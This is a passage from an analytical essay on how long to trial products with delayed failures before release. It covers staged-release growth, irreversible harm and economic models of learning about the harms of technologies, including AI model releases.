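The formula assumes that a hidden failure is as likely to appear in the first week as in any later one, which is wrong for a failure with a fixed delay. If the failure appears only in week 40 and the other figures stay the same, releasing at once has an expected loss of 100. A 40-week trial loses 80 to delay and removes the risk. A 30-week trial loses 60 to delay and leaves the whole risk in place, so its total expected loss is 160, which is worse than having no trial.

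Waiting out the full delay is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than *qD*/*c*, or 50 weeks here. HPE's drives failed after 195 weeks of running, far beyond that limit. A team that reviews its trial every week can easily make the wrong decision about this kind of failure, because it will see nothing new at 39 reviews in a row.

A shorter trial can still give early warning if the testers keep monitoring its units after release. If the trial units started eight weeks before the first customer's and never stop, they will reach week 40 eight weeks before anyone else's. That may be enough time to write and distribute a repair for a software fault. This would have worked for HPE's drives, provided that the test drives ran without a break. It works less well for a drug like fialuridine, which had already caused harm by the time anyone could detect it.

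For trials with delayed results, Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017) worked out in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response* when it is best to run no trial, a trial of fixed size, or a sequential trial, which can stop as results come in. Stopping early saves little if the team has enrolled almost everyone before it sees the first outcome. In an earlier version of the model, Chick and colleagues also let the number of patients who could still benefit from the decision fall as the trial grew. For a rare disease, a very large trial could leave few patients to benefit from its result.

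### How fast a staged release can grow

A staged release widens access in steps and treats the earlier users as a trial for the later ones. If *r* users join each week and harm takes *L* weeks to show, about *rL* users will have joined before the first sign can appear. With 500 new users a week and a delay of eight weeks, that is 4,000 people. If the doctors in the fialuridine trial had kept adding patients at their initial pace of ten a month, they would have exposed about 30 people instead of 15 before the first one collapsed.

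When harm affects only a share *p* of units, an average of 1/*p* units join, up to and including the first one harmed. Another *rL* join before that harm shows, so the average number exposed is 1/*p* + *rL*. Multiplying by *p* gives the average number harmed, 1 + *prL*. If the harm affects one user in 1,000, the release above reaches about 5,000 users before the first sign of harm and harms about five of them.

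A team that wants at most *M* units exposed before the first possible warning has to keep *r* below *M*/*L*. If *M* is 400 people and *L* is eight weeks, the limit is 50 people a week. At that rate, a product would take almost 400 years to reach a million users, so the pace has to rise as evidence comes in.

The rule of three suggests how quickly a release can grow. If *N* units have got past the latency period unharmed, the risk is probably no higher than 3/*N*, so adding another *N* units should harm about three of them at most. The release can therefore double once per latency period. Starting with 400 people, it would reach a million in 96 weeks if the latency period is eight weeks, or in 12 days if it is one day.

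If the true risk is one in 10,000, releasing the product to a million people at once would harm 100 of them. A release that doubles in this way and stops at the first case would harm between one and two on average. This reduction depends on staff recognising the first case, and they often don't. Health officials had 15 reports of bowel obstruction before they suspended the first rotavirus vaccine.

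The other danger is that harm takes longer to appear than the team assumed. If it takes 24 weeks and the release doubles every eight, the release will double twice more before the first case appears, and about four times as many people will be harmed.

### Harm that cannot be undone

If engineers can reverse a release, *D* covers only the damage done before they notice the failure and act. If they cannot, it also covers everything that follows. Making *D* ten times larger changes the best length of a trial as follows:

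| Weekly rate of discovery, μ | Best length if *D* = 1,000 | Best length if *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 0.05 | 18 weeks | 64 weeks |
| 0.01 | 0 weeks | 161 weeks |

The slowest trial changes most, from not worth starting to worth running for three years. By then the team would have lost 322 to the delay and would still face an expected loss of 200. When the loss is this large and the test this slow, it may be better not to release.

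Delaying an irreversible release also keeps open the choice of whether to release. Once developers publish an AI model's weights, for example, they cannot take the copies back. Waiting can therefore make sense even when the expected benefits of releasing now exceed the expected harms, as long as the developers are likely to learn something in the meantime that could change their decision.

A release can also become harder to reverse over time. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models people who lose skills while they rely on AI. In its illustrative example, a temporary increase in the benefit of AI can have lasting effects on adoption if it lasts about four months or more. That figure depends on the assumed rate at which people's skills change. But it suggests a problem for long trials with real users, who may no longer be able to do without the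 product by the time the results are in.

### Learning from use and learning from time

The discussion so far has assumed that all the information comes from the trial. Economists have also asked whether releasing a product more widely might be the best way to learn if it is harmful. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about where the information comes from and whether a release can be reversed.

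Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, studied a new machine that may be good or bad. In the simplest case, a good machine never breaks down, while a bad one breaks down at random at a constant rate. Each day without a breakdown makes the user a little more confident that the machine is good, and the first breakdown proves it is bad. The best policy is to use the machine until it breaks down, unless it is so likely to be bad at the outset that it isn't worth starting. The paper gives the example of lithium-ion batteries in aircraft. After incidents on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to an older type of battery for its A350.

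Their formula can justify considerable risk. Suppose an old machine costs 2 a year to run, a bad new one breaks down every two years on average at a cost of 10, and future costs are discounted at 5% a year. A user who ignored the value of learning would try the new machine only if the chance that it was bad was below 40%. A user who counted that value would accept a chance of up to 88%, because they could abandon a bad machine after one breakdown but would save money indefinitely with a good one. If a breakdown cost 1,000 instead of 10, this limit would drop to about 4%.

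This reasoning does not hold for failures that appear late, because a bad machine's hazard is no longer constant. If bad batteries catch fire only after their third year, two years without a fire are no evidence that a battery is good.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, were far more cautious. In their model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology such as generative AI slowly at first and speed up later. Its productivity grows faster than the old technology's, but it might turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger only as time passes, at the same speed however many industries use the technology, so wider use adds risk without adding information.

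In their example, the chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster that is coming takes an average of 20 years to strike, and an industry has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only if the damage is larger than what the technology produces.

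In the example, the two technologies also start out equally good, so an industry that delays for a year at the beginning gives up almost nothing. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no industry should adopt the new technology in roughly the first 18 years of the slower-growth case. The result would be different for a technology that was already much better than the old one. The two authors ask readers to interpret the results with caution, and they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn.

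In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) compares learning about harms from use with what he calls "lab learning", which needs no adoption. In his two-period model of learning from use, the chance of detecting a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of people who use it.

In this example, full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The laboratory detects a harmful technology half the time. The table shows the best level of use in the first period.

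| How people learn, and whether they can go back | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| From use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| From use, irreversible | 69% | 42% |
| In a laboratory, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

With a 28% chance of harm, the technology's expected damage of 1.12 exceeds its benefit. Yet everyone should try it if people can learn from use and go back, because a good chance of a safe second period justifies the risk of one bad period. If they cannot go back, a smaller release still makes sense. With a 20% chance of harm, irreversibility changes the best choice from full release to partial release. If nobody can go back but a laboratory can supply the information, the best choice is to wait.

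In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) points out that laboratory tests suit drugs and building materials better than products whose effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and change people's behaviour only once many of them use it. Gans argues for running more small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than pausing AI development.

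But his case for faster adoption depends on harm showing up before the second decision. If harm takes three periods to appear, people will learn nothing about it from full use in the first period by the time they make that decision, and they will go on using a harmful technology in the belief that it passed. When failures appear late, it is better to start some use early and keep it small until the latency has passed.

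*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models feedback that arrives gradually. Adopters of a technology cannot go back, and each one produces a steady stream of information from then on. A planner has a reason to expand, because more adopters mean faster learning, and a reason to hold back, because later decisions will be better informed. The planner tends to expand more than it would without learning when the outlook is poor, and less when the outlook is good, as in Gans's irreversible case.

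In this model, as with a constant hazard, more adopters can make up for less time. That no longer works when the hazard rises.

These models also give different results when everyone decides alone. Laiho and colleagues find that people adopt too slowly, because each would prefer to learn from someone else's experience. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Under the stopping formula, a company that bears a fifth of *D* would cut the 6.4-week trial to 3.2 weeks and skip the 18-week trial. A company's own choice of trial length is therefore a poor guide to the right length when others bear most of the harm.

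### Harm that may already be under way

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) comes closest to the problem of late failure. In its model, something growing past an unknown limit triggers a catastrophe, which strikes only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on thin ice who may still have time to turn back after the first crack, except that the planner in the model cannot see the crack. Amazon's Kinesis failure was similar in that errors began only some time after engineers had finished adding servers.

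Liski and Salanié call the chance that past growth has already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past". Suppose an expansion had a 10% chance of triggering a failure that takes 20 weeks on average to appear. The legacy would be 10% right after the expansion, about 4% after 20 weeks without a failure, and about 0.6% after 60. Two services with the same number of users and no failures so far can therefore have very different risks if one reached its present size last month and the other a year ago.

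The best response to a large legacy depends on whether cutting back would reduce the damage. If it would, the planner may do best to cut back at once, wait while the legacy shrinks, and then resume growth, perhaps beyond the old level. If cutting back would hardly help, a larger legacy is a reason to expand more and enjoy the benefits while they last. That approach seldom suits a product release, because each new user is usually one more person who could be harmed. A team that expands quickly and then begins to worry should usually reduce use and wait, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

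Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from time and allow the two to interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after enough time has passed. They show that when a regulator knows less than the company, and the company is more willing to take risks, the regulator can get the best worst-case result by limiting how far the company may expand in each period and revising the limit as evidence comes in. The limit is the level the regulator would choose itself, given what it knows. The company may go more slowly, and if it does so because it expects bad news, the public benefits too.

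The doubling rule for staged release is a crude speed limit of this kind. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such limits have good properties but do not calculate one for a real product. They also do not say who should set the limit or how to enforce it.

### The case against long trials

The weekly cost *c* includes harm to people who are waiting for the product. American children went without a rotavirus vaccine for years while companies tested safer ones, and patients would have had more relapses if the natalizumab trial had run longer. These losses are easier to overlook than a death caused by a product, because nobody can identify the patients whom an earlier release would have saved.

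Delaying a release can also hold back defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines the decision to withhold an AI model that anyone could otherwise download, and measures the delay separately for attackers and defenders. If attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere, withholding this one barely slows them but still keeps it from people who would use it for defence.

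One option is to give defenders the model before the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models releases such as the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a game between attackers and defenders. Early access for defenders was better than immediate public release across the range of costs tested, and the best head start was 12 or 24 rounds, depending on the set-up. Defenders' use during that time can also serve as a trial, though it will not show how the public would use the model.

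The best-known proposal for a long wait in AI was a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the letter looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about harms that appear quickly, but three years without a disaster is weaker evidence about harms that take longer to develop.

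*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing development for safety research earlier with pausing later. Knowledge gained early protects more of the development that follows, but it loses more of its value by the time a given later model is developed. Research may also be more productive later, when models are stronger. Pausing first was best in a scenario where research stayed equally productive and everything learned carried over to later models.

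Trial findings also go out of date. A company that replaces its model every eight weeks will have replaced the tested version twice by the end of an 18-week trial. If each replacement has an 80% chance of keeping a given fault, there is a 64% chance that the fault is still in the current version. The trial can therefore still be worth finishing, although its results come too late to help decide whether to release the version tested.
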